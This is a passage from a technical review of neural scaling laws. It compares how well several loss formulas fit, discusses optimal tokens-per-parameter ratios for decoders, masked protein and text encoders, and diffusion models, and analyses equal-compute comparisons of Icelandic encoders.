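With k = 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. With k below 1, the two penalties interact, much as they did in Kaplan's joint formula, where an outer exponent of 0.103 had the same effect. If both penalties equal 1 and k is 0.4, the part of the loss above E is 2^0.4, or 1.320. Halving one penalty lowers it by 0.143, and halving both lowers it by 0.320, which is more than twice as much. In Chinchilla's formula, halving both would lower the loss exactly twice as much as halving one.

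If data and parameter count reinforce each other, the value of extra text depends on the size of the model trained on it. An experiment at a single model size therefore cannot measure the value of data in general.

### How much better the coupled formulas fit

Videau and colleagues compared the laws on two sets of training runs. The first was 404 of Li and colleagues' runs, which trained models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters on 1 to 512 billion tokens. The second was Meta's own grid of 134 runs, which trained models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters on 316 million to 316 billion tokens. They held some runs back, fitted each law to the rest and measured the average percentage error of the predicted loss.

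| Runs held back | Source of runs | Chinchilla | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs inside the grid | Li and colleagues | 0.77 | 1.73 | 0.41 |
| | Meta | 0.81 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | Li and colleagues | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 |
| | Meta | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| More training tokens | Li and colleagues | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 |
| | Meta | 1.44 | 4.45 | 0.58 |
| Far larger on both | Li and colleagues | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
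| | Meta | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |

Skaling usually cuts the error by a factor of two or three. The one large exception is Li and colleagues' largest runs, where the three laws are practically tied.

Farseer had an advantage in its developers' tests, but it does badly in Meta's, often worse than the simpler formula it was meant to replace. Videau and colleagues tried several ways of fitting it, including Li and colleagues' own procedure, and did not find a substantially better one. Farseer's nine constants may be hard to estimate.

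A formula such as Chinchilla's can predict the loss very well and still misplace the best split between model size and data, because that split depends on tiny differences in loss. An error of 0.8% on a loss of 2.5 is 0.02, while models of 500 million and 1 billion parameters differed by only 0.003 in the equal-compute sweep for an encoder-sized budget.

Chinchilla's formula is accurate in the middle of the grid, but its errors grow towards the corners, where a model is very large or very small for the amount of text it processes in training. Encoders are towards the small-model corner. Meta's smallest models processed up to about 2,400 tokens per parameter, while RoBERTa-Base processed 16,800, so using any of these laws to make a prediction for RoBERTa-Base would require extrapolation.

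Chinchilla's additive formula is sometimes about as accurate as Skaling. On DeepMind's original runs, as Epoch AI recovered them, the fitted k is 0.77 and the two formulas perform about equally well. Skaling is slightly better at predicting longer training and slightly worse at predicting larger models. On a set of runs trained on computer code, k is between 0.77 and 0.90, compared with 0.31 to 0.45 on the two main grids. Videau and colleagues think the training recipe may partly explain the difference, since poorly tuned runs can hide or exaggerate the interaction.

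The coupled formula is more practical for anyone with little compute. Videau and colleagues refitted the laws using only the edges of each grid, where the smallest models were trained on a range of token counts and models of all sizes were trained on very few tokens. This cut the compute for the fitting runs to between a tenth and a fifth of what the full grid needs. On Meta's largest held-out runs, Chinchilla's error rose to 14.6%, while Skaling's was 1.2%.

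### Better fits, different advice

Adding the exponent k changes the recommended split only because refitting the formula to the same runs gives different values for A, B, α and β. If those values stayed the same, the best split would still satisfy αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because raising the sum of the two penalties to a power does not move its minimum.

When extrapolated from Li and colleagues' runs to 2 × 10^25 operations, Chinchilla's formula gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling gives 20 to 40. That is a 10- to 20-fold gap, based on figures from Videau and colleagues' detailed analysis, although they describe it as 100-fold in another passage. They also estimated the best ratio without any formula, by looking for the point where a 1% increase in tokens lowers the loss as much as a 1% increase in parameters. With both of their methods, the best ratio fell as compute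 rose, as Skaling predicts.

The additive fit is nearly flat, so its optimum must be close to 300 tokens per parameter at 10^21 operations, which is well within the range of the data. The same formula gives about 20 on DeepMind's runs.

Li and colleagues concluded the opposite from their own experiment. With Farseer, the best ratio rises steadily with compute, and 20 is the best ratio only between about 10^20 and 10^21 operations. The model-free estimates support Skaling on this point. But when Videau and colleagues fitted Skaling to Meta's own grid, the ratio rose with compute, and they concluded that the direction depends on the text and the architecture. Czech and colleagues collected published fits on text and found that β is usually larger than α, which makes the best ratio fall slowly as compute grows.

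Other changes to the formula have similar effects. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) introduces a three-term law that accounts for batch size. The law reduces to Chinchilla's form if the batch size is always optimal, but the best model sizes it implies match those from a direct fit of Chinchilla's formula only within a small range of compute. The paper concludes that the law is not the most reliable tool for dividing compute between model size and data.

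### Whether 20 tokens per parameter is a constant

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, found a lower optimal ratio, about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend between 10^19 and 10^22 operations. The researchers trained more than 500 decoders on 11 versions of two large web corpora, most of them filtered in different ways, with 53 combinations of model size and training length for each version. The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, counting embeddings, and were trained on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens.

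Filtering the text doesn't seem to explain the low figure, because the ratio was about the same for every selection method. DeepSeek had earlier found that the best exponent varied with the corpus, with 0.58 on OpenWebText2, and attributed this to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same corpus. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs were long enough to repeat some of the text, which would make extra tokens less useful and favour larger models.

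*Neural Scaling Universality* offers a reason why the ratio might move while the exponent stays put. Its formula fixes both exponents at one third, so that the loss above the floor is c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3). Setting the two terms equal gives the best ratio:

D/N = (c_D/c_N)^3.

The best ratio is proportional to the cube of c_D, so raising c_D by 26% doubles it. Any change to the recipe or the text that makes training slightly more efficient for data than for size could therefore shift the ratio a lot, though size and data would still grow together. On this view, the ratio of 20 is specific to DeepMind's 2022 setup.

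At the encoder-sized budget of 9 × 10^19 operations, the published ratios give these model sizes.

| Source | Tokens per parameter | Best size |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural Scaling Universality*, from DeepMind's runs | 36 | 650 million |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 20 | 870 million |
| Porian and colleagues, on RefinedWeb | 14 to 16 | 1.0 billion |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | 10 to 12 | 1.1 to 1.2 billion |

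The sources do not all count parameters the same way, so the comparison is rough. But the sizes differ by less than a factor of two, and the loss is nearly flat across that range.

The Apple study found that the choice of text mattered far more than the exact ratio. Models trained on documents similar to the benchmark questions needed 4.7 times less compute to match the accuracy of models trained on unfiltered text. That figure overstates the benefit, because the researchers matched documents to the training questions of the same ten benchmarks they used for scoring. When they matched documents to 39 other benchmarks, the reduction in compute was still about threefold.

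The best amount of filtering also depended on the training compute. On one corpus, keeping only the top 3% of the text worked best at 10^20 operations, and keeping 30% worked best at 10^23. Most encoders are trained with compute near the lower figure, so if this pattern holds for them, a developer would do better to train on a small, carefully chosen part of the web than on all of it.

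## Scaling laws fitted to models trained by masked prediction

The formulas so far describe decoders, and the best split between model size and data may differ for models trained by masked prediction. Researchers have measured this split for protein encoders, English text encoders and masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks. In each case, at a compute budget typical of encoders, the best model is smaller than the best next-token model and processes more tokens. There is less agreement about the allocation exponent.

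### What masking could change

Suppose that an encoder learns only from the tokens it has to predict, about one in seven with 15% masking. Processing D tokens is then worth m × D tokens of next-token training, where m is the hidden share, and Chinchilla's formula becomes

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/(mD)^β.

Because α and β are nearly equal, the best model for a given budget is about √m times as large as before, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is about 1/m times as high. With m = 0.15, the best model has 39% as many parameters, and the ratio rises from 20 to about 130. The exponent doesn't change, since m is the same at every budget.

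The assumption is crude. The network may learn more from predicting a word using the words on both sides than from using only those to the left, which may be why masked training converged almost as fast as left-to-right training in the BERT experiments. Two-sided context also makes hidden tokens easier to predict, and it may change how quickly the loss falls as the model or the amount of text grows. Those rates, α and β, determine the exponent, so the exponent could change too.

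### Protein encoders

A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. A protein encoder treats each letter as a token and learns to fill in hidden letters. The vectors it produces help predict a protein's shape or function. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists encoders that range from 8 million to 98 billion parameters, many of them trained on the same database, UniRef50.

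Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough measurement in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*. They trained more than 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters, some by masked prediction and some by next-token prediction. They used a new collection of 939 million proteins, or 194 billion tokens, and most runs went through it no more than once. For each objective, they trained models of different sizes at each of seven compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^21 operations.

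The exponent relating the best model size to compute was 0.776 for masked prediction and 0.578 for next-token prediction. The fitted formulas imply that with ten times the compute, the best masked model is 6 times as large and processes 1.7 times as many tokens, while the best next-token model is 3.8 times as large and processes 2.6 times as many.

| Compute | Masked: parameters | Masked: tokens | Next-token: parameters | Next-token: tokens |
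|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 5.8 million | 28 billion | 32 million | 4.9 billion |
| 10^19 | 34 million | 47 billion | 120 million | 13 billion |
| 10^20 | 205 million | 80 billion | 460 million | 34 billion |
| 10^21 | 1.2 billion | 137 billion | 1.7 billion | 90 billion |

Within the tested range, the best masked model is always smaller than the best next-token model, although its higher exponent could suggest that masked models should be larger. It is much smaller at the lowest compute budgets and catches up in size at about 10^22 operations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its token count grows slowly because models learn more from each token through masked prediction. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the table, where the best masked model processes more tokens than the best next-token model at every budget.

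The way of counting parameters that inflated Kaplan's exponent probably doesn't explain the 0.776 here, because protein models have a vocabulary of a few dozen tokens and so have tiny embedding tables. Other fits to the same project's runs gave similar or lower exponents. A fit to all the final losses gave about 0.77, and a separate set of models with eight experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, gave 0.74. Chinchilla's formula, fitted to 110 masked runs, has α = 0.042 and β = 0.099, which implies 0.70. At 10^20 operations, this fit gives a best size of about 230 million parameters, close to the 205 million in the table.

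The choice of runs may have raised the exponent a little. Cheng and colleagues excluded any run that needed more than 200 billion tokens, which at 10^21 operations removes every model below about 830 million parameters. They also excluded runs with fewer than 20,000 updates, which removes the largest models at small budgets. Both rules can make the apparent best size rise more steeply with compute, although they applied to both objectives.

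### Testing the protein law at a larger scale

To test the law, Cheng and colleagues trained a model with the same compute that Meta had used for a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, a widely used protein encoder. ESM-2 had processed a trillion tokens. According to the law, the best use of that compute was a model with 10.7 billion parameters that processed 260 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on eight tasks, the larger model scored higher than ESM-2 on six, tied on predicting which amino acids touch each other, and scored lower on predicting where in the cell a protein ends up. Most of the gains were small, such as 0.72 against 0.69 on classifying protein folds.

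This comparison has the same weakness as the one between RoBERTa and BERT, because the data changed along with the model size. ESM-2 was trained on about 45 passes through a corpus of roughly 20 billion tokens, while the new model was trained on ten times as many unique tokens.

In a second, cleaner comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, about five passes over their own data, using the same compute as the 10.7-billion-parameter model. On proteins unlike those in the training data, the smaller model's perplexity was 10.33 and the larger one's was 10.21, so a nearly fourfold difference in size changed the loss by about 0.01. They noted that the smaller model is easier to run and fine-tune, and suggested a scaling law that accounts for repeated data. Both models used 17 times more compute than the largest budget in the fit, so the comparison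 provides little evidence about the law's accuracy at the scale of most encoders.

Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports the idea that masked models learn slowly because they predict so few tokens. Models that used 10 to 20% of their compute on next-token prediction and the rest on masked prediction generally reached a lower masked loss than models that used all of it on masked prediction. Cheng and colleagues think this is because next-token training computes a loss on every amino acid.

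### A protein study with the opposite exponent

Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, trained masked protein encoders with 5 to 650 million parameters on 6.5 to 20.8 billion tokens, in a single pass. As compute C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.27 and the token count as C^0.71. Unusually, most of the extra compute goes to data. With ten times the compute, the best model is 1.9 times as large and trains on 5 times as many tokens. They describe the growth in model size as sublinear, which is also true of Cheng's fit (exponent 0.776) and Chinchilla's (0.50).

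Serrano and colleagues also found that models of every size stopped improving at a loss of about 2.4. A model with 35 million parameters reached that level after one hour on a single H100 processor, with a perplexity of 11.43. The 15-billion-parameter ESM-2, which took tens of thousands of times more compute, has a published perplexity of 10.98. They concluded that scaling laws from text do not transfer to proteins and that the goal should be to reach the plateau quickly.

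The exponent of 0.27 is weak evidence. The token counts span only a factor of three, and if all models end at the same loss, noise mostly determines which size looks best at a given budget. Kaplan's joint formula, fitted to the same runs, gave a negative value for a constant that must be positive. Another calculation in the paper, based on the compute each size needs to reach the plateau, gives a best size of 50.6 billion parameters at 10^17 operations. With that budget, such a model could process only about 330,000 tokens, or roughly a thousand proteins.

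The plateau may come from the training recipe. The learning rate started at 0.00001, 12 to 60 times lower than the peak rates Cheng and colleagues used, and fell by 0.1% every million tokens. After 6.5 billion tokens, it would be about 0.15% of its starting value. Serrano and colleagues repeated some runs without the decay and found the same plateau, but they kept the low starting rate. Cheng and colleagues saw no plateau at that level. In their fit, the best masked loss falls from 2.5 at 10^18 operations to under 2.0 at 10^21.

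The 35-million-parameter result is also less striking than it looks, because Serrano and colleagues measured the small model's perplexity on their own test proteins but took the ESM-2 figure from another paper. They did not test how useful the small model's vectors were. Still, their result and the 2.8-billion-parameter comparison both suggest that a larger encoder gains little on unfamiliar proteins.

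### Masked diffusion on text

BERT hides the same small share of the tokens in every text. A masked diffusion model trains on texts with anywhere from almost none to all of their tokens hidden, so that it can write text by starting with only blanks and filling them in over several steps.

Masked diffusion models, like BERT, use context from both sides, so they offer a way to compare masked and next-token training on the same English text. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) reports equal-compute sweeps at five budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations, the range of BERT's training. The best masked diffusion models had about half as many parameters as the best next-token models. Because diffusion hides half the tokens on average, the hidden-share argument predicts 71% as many, which is the right direction but too small a reduction.

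The loss fell with compute at about the same rate for both kinds of model, but the masked diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. A simpler training loss, which weights every hidden token equally, reduced this to 14 times and made the best models even smaller.

That gap does not mean that BERT-style training is 14 times less efficient. A diffusion model's loss is comparable to a decoder's because it measures how well the model can produce an entire text from nothing. BERT's loss measures an easier task, since BERT can always see most of the text. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also disputes the method behind the original 16-fold estimate, correcting both the count of operations used to set the length of each run and the way researchers calculated the multiple from the fitted laws.

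Sahoo and colleagues found that diffusion and next-token models have similar allocation exponents. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concluded that all types of diffusion model should grow faster with compute than next-token models, based on five sizes from 25 to 570 million parameters. However, it used next-token exponents from the literature, which came from models trained on different text with different recipes. Sahoo and colleagues trained their own next-token models on the same text as their diffusion models, which makes theirs the better comparison. But they used one batch size for every model, which Porian and colleagues found can raise an exponent.

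### English text encoders

Megi Dervishi and others at Meta presented a scaling law for BERT-style English encoders in *Training Compute-Optimal Transformer Encoder Models* (2025). Dervishi, Videau and LeCun build on it in *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026), where they put the best ratio of data to model size at about 15 and consider anything from 10 to 100 reasonable.

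Dervishi and colleagues' figure is the ratio of tokens to the operations the model needs per token, so it can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Their BERT with 239 million parameters used 6.8 × 10^19 operations to process 50 billion tokens, or about 1.4 billion operations per token. At a ratio of 15, it should process about 20 billion tokens, which is 85 per parameter. The range from 10 to 100 corresponds to roughly 60 to 570 tokens per parameter. BERT-Large, at 125 to 385, falls inside this range, while RoBERTa-Base's 16,800 is about 30 times the upper end.

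For the budget of 9 × 10^19 operations used earlier, the laws for masked and next-token training give these best models.

| Training objective and data | Parameters | Processed tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, text (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 870 million | 17 billion | 20 |
| Masked, text (Dervishi and colleagues) | about 400 million | 37 billion | about 90 |
| Next-token, proteins (Cheng and colleagues) | 430 million | 32 billion | 75 |
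| Masked, proteins (Cheng and colleagues) | 190 million | 79 billion | 415 |

On both text and proteins, masked prediction roughly halves the best model size and raises the number of tokens per parameter about fivefold compared with next-token prediction. The hidden-share argument predicts a fivefold rise for Dervishi and colleagues' BERT, which masks 20% of tokens, and a 6.7-fold rise for the protein models, which mask 15%. The close match on text may be partly luck, because published tokens-per-parameter ratios for next-token models vary from about 10 to 36. On proteins, the prediction holds only around this budget. A fixed hidden share cannot explain why the rise is more than thirtyfold at 10^18 operations and only about twofold at 10^21.

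By this law, a developer with 9 × 10^19 operations should train an encoder a little larger than BERT-Large. That is less than half the size Chinchilla's rule gives, but more than three times the size of RoBERTa-Base.

Dervishi and colleagues recommend increasing model size and data together, and they kept the ratio at 20 in all their scaling runs, from 2 × 10^18 to 10^21 operations. A constant ratio amounts to an allocation exponent of about one half, the same as Chinchilla's. They used it as a working rule and did not test other exponents. A less formal observation agrees with the table. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) reports that, among BERT models trained on far more tokens than they had parameters, a larger model trained on fewer tokens reached a lower training loss for the same compute.

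### How far the protein results carry over

The exponent of 0.776 probably does not apply to English. Even with next-token prediction, the exponent was 0.578 for proteins and about 0.50 for text, so part of the difference comes from the data. Masked prediction raised the protein exponent by about 0.2, but neither the diffusion sweeps nor the practice of Dervishi and colleagues suggests a similar increase for text.

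Token counts transfer even less well, because there is much less to learn from a protein token than from a text token. Guessing evenly among 20 amino acids gives a loss of 3.0, and the best models in Cheng and colleagues' sweeps reached about 2.0. Guessing evenly among 50,000 text tokens gives a loss of 10.8, and an encoder of BERT-Base's size in the RoBERTa experiments reached about 1.3. The ratio of 415 tokens per parameter for proteins therefore can't be used to estimate the ratio for English.

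Token counts also overstate how much distinct data a protein corpus contains, because evolution produces families of similar proteins and a new sequence may add little to what a model has learned from its relatives. UniRef50 groups sequences that are at least 50% identical, and Cheng and colleagues applied a stricter limit of 30% similarity to the sequences they added. They found that a 3-billion-parameter masked model overfitted when trained repeatedly on a 15-billion-token protein corpus, and suggested that two-sided context makes memorising easier.

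Text representations of molecules also have a small vocabulary. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) introduces MIST, a family of encoders trained by masked prediction on chemical formulas written as text. Its developers fitted scaling laws that include a penalty for badly chosen training settings, and used them to decide how to train models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model is 64 times the size of the family's 28-million-parameter encoder and learned from about 8 times as many molecules. If both made the same number of passes over their data, the exponent is about 0.66, between Cheng's value for masked proteins and Chinchilla's. However, two models are too few to establish an exponent, and the developers may have had other reasons for choosing those sizes.

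### When a lower masked loss gives worse vectors

All these laws predict pretraining loss. Dervishi and colleagues tested whether larger masked models also produce better vectors. They trained eight BERT models at a constant ratio of data to model size, then evaluated them both with fine-tuning and with frozen weights, where only a simple classifier on top learned from the labelled examples.

Larger BERT models did better when fine-tuned, but with frozen weights, scores eventually fell as the models grew, even though the masked loss kept improving. The two largest frozen models, both above 500 million parameters, scored below the smallest, which was about a tenth of their size. On GLUE, the frozen 239-million-parameter model averaged 67.4, while a 1.21-billion-parameter one averaged 64.6.

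Dervishi and colleagues suspect that the last layers specialise in reconstructing hidden tokens, at the expense of more general information. Vectors from earlier layers did score one to two points higher on average. But the larger BERT runs were also unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss, which may explain some of the decline.

Their alternative, CrossBERT, moves the reconstruction into a small separate network that reads the encoder's vectors. Its frozen scores kept rising with size. It also hides each half of a text in turn, so that every token contributes to the loss, which halved the training data needed for the same performance. This gain fits the idea that ordinary masked training makes too few predictions. The best ratio of tokens to parameters may therefore change with the form of masking.

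## Small and large encoders compared at equal compute

Under the scaling law of Dervishi and colleagues, a text encoder uses its compute reasonably well at between about 60 and 570 tokens per parameter. That law predicts the masked loss, but most developers want good scores after fine-tuning. The direct test is to train a small and a large encoder with the same recipe and the same compute, fine-tune both and compare their scores. Few researchers have set out to do this, but several have trained families of encoders that contain such pairs.

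### Two early experiments

Google's T5 is an encoder-decoder: its encoder reads a text with some words removed, and its decoder writes the missing words. This denoising task is close to masked prediction, but roughly half of T5's weights are in the decoder. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, asked how best to use four times the compute of their baseline, a 220-million-parameter model that had processed about 34 billion tokens.

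| Use of the compute | Tokens per parameter | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (a quarter of the compute) | 160 | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Four times the steps | 620 | 85.3 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| Four times the batch size | 620 | 84.6 | 82.5 | 74.6 |
| Twice the size, twice the steps | 160 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| Four times the size | 40 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 78.0 |

SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE. On all three benchmarks, both options with a larger model beat both options that only added tokens. Raffel and colleagues saw no large difference between doubling both model size and training steps and quadrupling model size alone, which suggests that the best split is somewhere in that range and that performance varies little around it. They also pointed out that a larger model takes more compute to fine-tune and run, while a small model's long pretraining happens only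 once.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The runs with more pretraining steps also had more fine-tuning steps, so they do not isolate the effect of pretraining. The larger models also had wider layers as well as more of them. *Scale Efficiently* (2022) later reported that depth and width strongly affect a model's scores after fine-tuning, though they hardly affect its pretraining loss. It also found the standard T5 sizes inefficient, so models of other shapes might have changed the ranking.

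Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Train Large, Then Compress*, ran a similar test on true encoders. They trained RoBERTa models with 3 to 24 layers and widths of 256 to 1,536 on books and Wikipedia, and measured progress by training time on a single V100 processor. Larger models reached a given masked loss sooner, even though each update took longer. This advantage also appeared when they counted operations instead of seconds, so it was not specific to their hardware. Total parameter count mattered much more than whether the parameters came from depth or width.

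They then checked that the larger models were no harder to fine-tune, by stopping the pretraining of models of several sizes at about the same masked loss. On MNLI, the 12-layer model with a width of 768 scored 84.3, the 24-layer model of the same width scored 85.2, and a 12-layer model with a width of 1,024 scored 85.5. The larger models had slightly better perplexities (4.0 and 3.9, against 4.3), which may explain their small lead.

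Li, Wallace and colleagues concluded that a developer with little compute should train a very large model and stop early, but their results support a weaker claim. The largest models trained no faster than the next size down, and the advantage of larger models depended on the amount of training text. With 5% of the corpus, about 170 million words, a 24-layer model trained no faster than a 12-layer one. With 1%, the largest models did worse because they overfitted.

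"Train Large, Then Compress" proposes shrinking a large model after training to reduce the resources needed to run it. RoBERTa models of several sizes were pretrained for a million seconds each, fine-tuned on MNLI, and then compressed by either storing the weights in fewer bits or setting the smallest weights to zero. Large models lost less accuracy than small ones, so a heavily compressed large model usually beat a lightly compressed small one of the same memory size. The paper reports memory and the number of remaining weights but not running speed, which depends on whether the hardware can skip the zeros.

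### The Icelandic encoders

The most useful family of encoders for comparing size with data comes from *Beyond IceBERT* (Einarsson, 2026). Einarsson trained Icelandic encoders in six sizes, from 12 million to 1 billion parameters, using the ModernBERT design and a single corpus of 9 billion tokens. Every size had a run at 80 tokens per parameter, with embeddings included in the parameter count, and the five smaller sizes also had a run at 160. Training masked 30% of the tokens for most of each run and 15% at the end. Einarsson then chose a learning rate for each task and fine-tuned each encoder with several random seeds.

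The table gives the scores at 80 tokens per parameter, followed by the scores at 160.

| Parameters | Tokens at 80 per parameter | Question answering | Entity tagging | Acceptability | Sentence errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1.0 billion | 48.2 → 46.5 | 88.7 → 89.2 | 43.2 → 46.4 | 38.6 → 39.6 |
| 25 million | 2.0 billion | 50.3 → 51.3 | 90.3 → 91.0 | 51.2 → 56.9 | 41.2 → 43.5 |
| 59 million | 4.8 billion | 52.7 → 54.1 | 92.2 → 92.8 | 63.2 → 66.2 | 45.2 → 46.4 |
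| 136 million | 10.9 billion | 54.3 → 54.6 | 93.3 → 93.6 | 67.5 → 70.0 | 47.4 → 48.2 |
| 378 million | 30.2 billion | 56.0 → 56.3 | 94.5 → 94.7 | 73.4 → 73.4 | 50.0 → 52.6 |
| 1 billion | 80.0 billion | 57.8 | 95.1 | 78.6 | 53.5 |

The first two tasks use F1. The other two, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether it contains an error, use Matthews correlation.

Doubling the tokens raised 18 of the 20 scores, left one unchanged and lowered one. Most of the gains were small, and many were within the uncertainty of a single score, which is about 1.5 points for question answering and 4 or 5 for acceptability. The 378-million-parameter model gained little on three of the four tasks. By then it had trained on the same 9 billion tokens more than six times, so much of its extra training was repetition.

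Growing the model from 136 to 378 million parameters, at a constant 80 tokens per parameter, raised scores on every task, by 1.7 points on question answering, 1.2 on entities, 5.9 on acceptability and 2.6 on sentence errors. But it took 7.7 times the compute, because the model and its token count both grew. Per doubling of compute, the gains were about 0.6, 0.4, 2.0 and 0.9 points, compared with 0.3, 0.3, 2.5 and 0.8 from doubling the tokens of the 136-million-parameter model. At this size, then, choosing between a larger model and more tokens matters little except for question answering, which favours the larger model.

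### Pairs with the same compute

Einarsson also produced runs of 10, 20 and 40 tokens per parameter. The learning rate stayed constant for most of each long run and fell only over the last 15%, so the model could be saved partway and used to complete a shorter run with its own decay. For example, a model saved at 8.5 tokens per parameter could complete the run of 10. The shorter runs therefore produced finished models, whereas Kaplan and colleagues used measurements taken partway through training.

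Compute is proportional to the parameter count squared times the tokens per parameter, so the 378-million-parameter model at 10 tokens per parameter, for example, took about as much compute as the 136-million-parameter model at 80. All the encoders in the table below started from random weights. The scores for runs of 10 and 20 tokens per parameter come from Einarsson's tables of differences between encoders, and the scores for the billion-parameter model are approximate.

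| Compute | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Question answering | Entity tagging | Acceptability | Sentence errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^16 | 12 million | 80 | 48.2 | 88.7 | 43.2 | 38.6 |
| 8 × 10^16 | 25 million | 20 | 49.2 | 88.9 | 45.9 | 40.6 |
| 9 × 10^18 | 136 million | 80 | 54.3 | 93.3 | 67.5 | 47.4 |
| 9 × 10^18 | 378 million | 10 | 52.1 | 92.3 | 62.3 | 45.9 |
| 1.8 × 10^19 | 136 million | 160 | 54.6 | 93.6 | 70.0 | 48.2 |
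| 1.7 × 10^19 | 378 million | 20 | 53.9 | 93.2 | 67.8 | 47.2 |
| 7 × 10^19 | 378 million | 80 | 56.0 | 94.5 | 73.4 | 50.0 |
| 6 × 10^19 | 1 billion | 10 | about 53 | about 93 | about 67 | about 47 |

Among encoders with at least 136 million parameters, the smaller one did better on every task in every comparison. On every task, the 59-million-parameter encoder trained on 80 tokens per parameter also beat the 136-million-parameter encoder trained on 20, despite using only three quarters as much compute.

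The larger model did better only in the smallest pair, and the way parameters were counted may explain why. About two thirds of the 12-million-parameter model's weights are in its embedding table, which adds little compute. If only the layers are counted, the 25-million-parameter model had the advantage of 1.6 times as much compute as the smaller one.

Some of the gaps are less certain than they look because Einarsson fine-tuned the models from shorter runs with learning rates chosen for the models trained on 80 tokens per parameter. Choosing a new rate for the 136-million-parameter model at 10 tokens per parameter raised its acceptability score from 52.7 to 56.3 and left question answering unchanged. A similar correction would remove most of the 378-million-parameter model's 5-point deficit on acceptability, but not its 2-point deficit on question answering. Acceptability scores also vary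 between pretraining runs. A repeat of the 378-million-parameter run at 80 tokens per parameter scored 3.1 points higher with the same recipe and random seed.

Runs that use equal compute can also take different amounts of time, because larger models use processors more efficiently. Einarsson estimates that the 136-million-parameter run took 4.5 hours on a machine with four H100 processors, and that a 378-million-parameter run with the same compute would take about 3.1. The larger model needs 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6.3 hours, to match the smaller one, so the smaller model is still ahead on time, but by less than on compute.

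Every larger model that lost had only 10 or 20 tokens per parameter, so these results don't show that data generally matters more than size. Those ratios are close to Chinchilla's for decoders, which the masked-prediction laws suggest is too low for encoders. The comparison at 1.8 × 10^19 operations gives a rough estimate of the best ratio. If scores fall off equally on both sides of the best size on a logarithmic scale, models at 20 and 160 tokens per parameter would tie when the best ratio was about 57, the midpoint on that scale. The model at 160 scored slightly higher, so the best ratio is probably somewhat above 57, which is consistent with the figure of roughly 90 from Dervishi and colleagues' law.

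The law also explains why Li, Wallace and colleagues found that larger models trained faster. A V100 running at a third of its peak speed for a million seconds performs about 4 × 10^19 operations. At 90 training tokens per parameter, the best encoder for that budget has about 270 million parameters, roughly twice as many as RoBERTa-Base.

The Icelandic runs don't test the opposite error, training a small model on too many tokens, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues did with RoBERTa-Base. To match the compute of the 378-million-parameter model at 80 tokens per parameter, the 136-million-parameter model would need more than 600 tokens per parameter, and Einarsson stopped at 160. If its gains per doubling of tokens stayed the same, it would end up well behind the larger model on question answering, slightly behind on entities and about level on the other two tasks. That extrapolation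 uses gains measured over a single doubling, and most of those gains are within the noise.

### A larger model on fewer tokens

The Icelandic study also includes nearly the reverse of the RoBERTa comparison, with a larger model that processed fewer tokens. IceBERT, the standard Icelandic encoder since 2022, is a RoBERTa-Base model with 163 million parameters that processed about 215 billion tokens. Einarsson's 378-million-parameter encoder processed 60 billion and was significantly better on part-of-speech tagging, entity tagging and all three measures of error detection. The differences on the other tasks were not significant, including question answering, where the larger model scored 56.3 and IceBERT scored 56.9.

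The two models took similar amounts of compute, unlike RoBERTa-Base and BERT-Large. The larger model used about 65% as much compute as IceBERT counting all parameters, or about 14% more counting only the layers.

Besides being larger, the newer model has a different architecture and tokenizer, and its corpus contains 9.4 billion unique tokens, against 2.7 billion for IceBERT. Einarsson therefore notes that the architecture alone cannot explain the improvement. Parameter count alone cannot explain it either, since the 406-million-parameter version of IceBERT gains only 0.8 points over the smaller version on question answering and 1.4 on sentence errors, and scores slightly lower on acceptability. The newer model, which is about the same size at 378 million parameters, beats the larger IceBERT by 4.1 points on sentence errors.

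Among encoders of similar size, training on more tokens seems to help. The 136-million-parameter encoder processed 22 billion tokens in training, a tenth of IceBERT's total, and trailed it by 2.3 points on question answering and 3.6 on acceptability. The same confounds apply, but here the lower-scoring encoder had the newer architecture and larger corpus.

The training objective could matter as much as the amount of data or the parameter count. An Icelandic ConvBERT with 107 million parameters scored 53.2 on sentence errors, level with the 378-million-parameter encoder. Like DeBERTaV3, it learned to spot replaced tokens instead of filling in hidden ones.

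### Starting from a trained model

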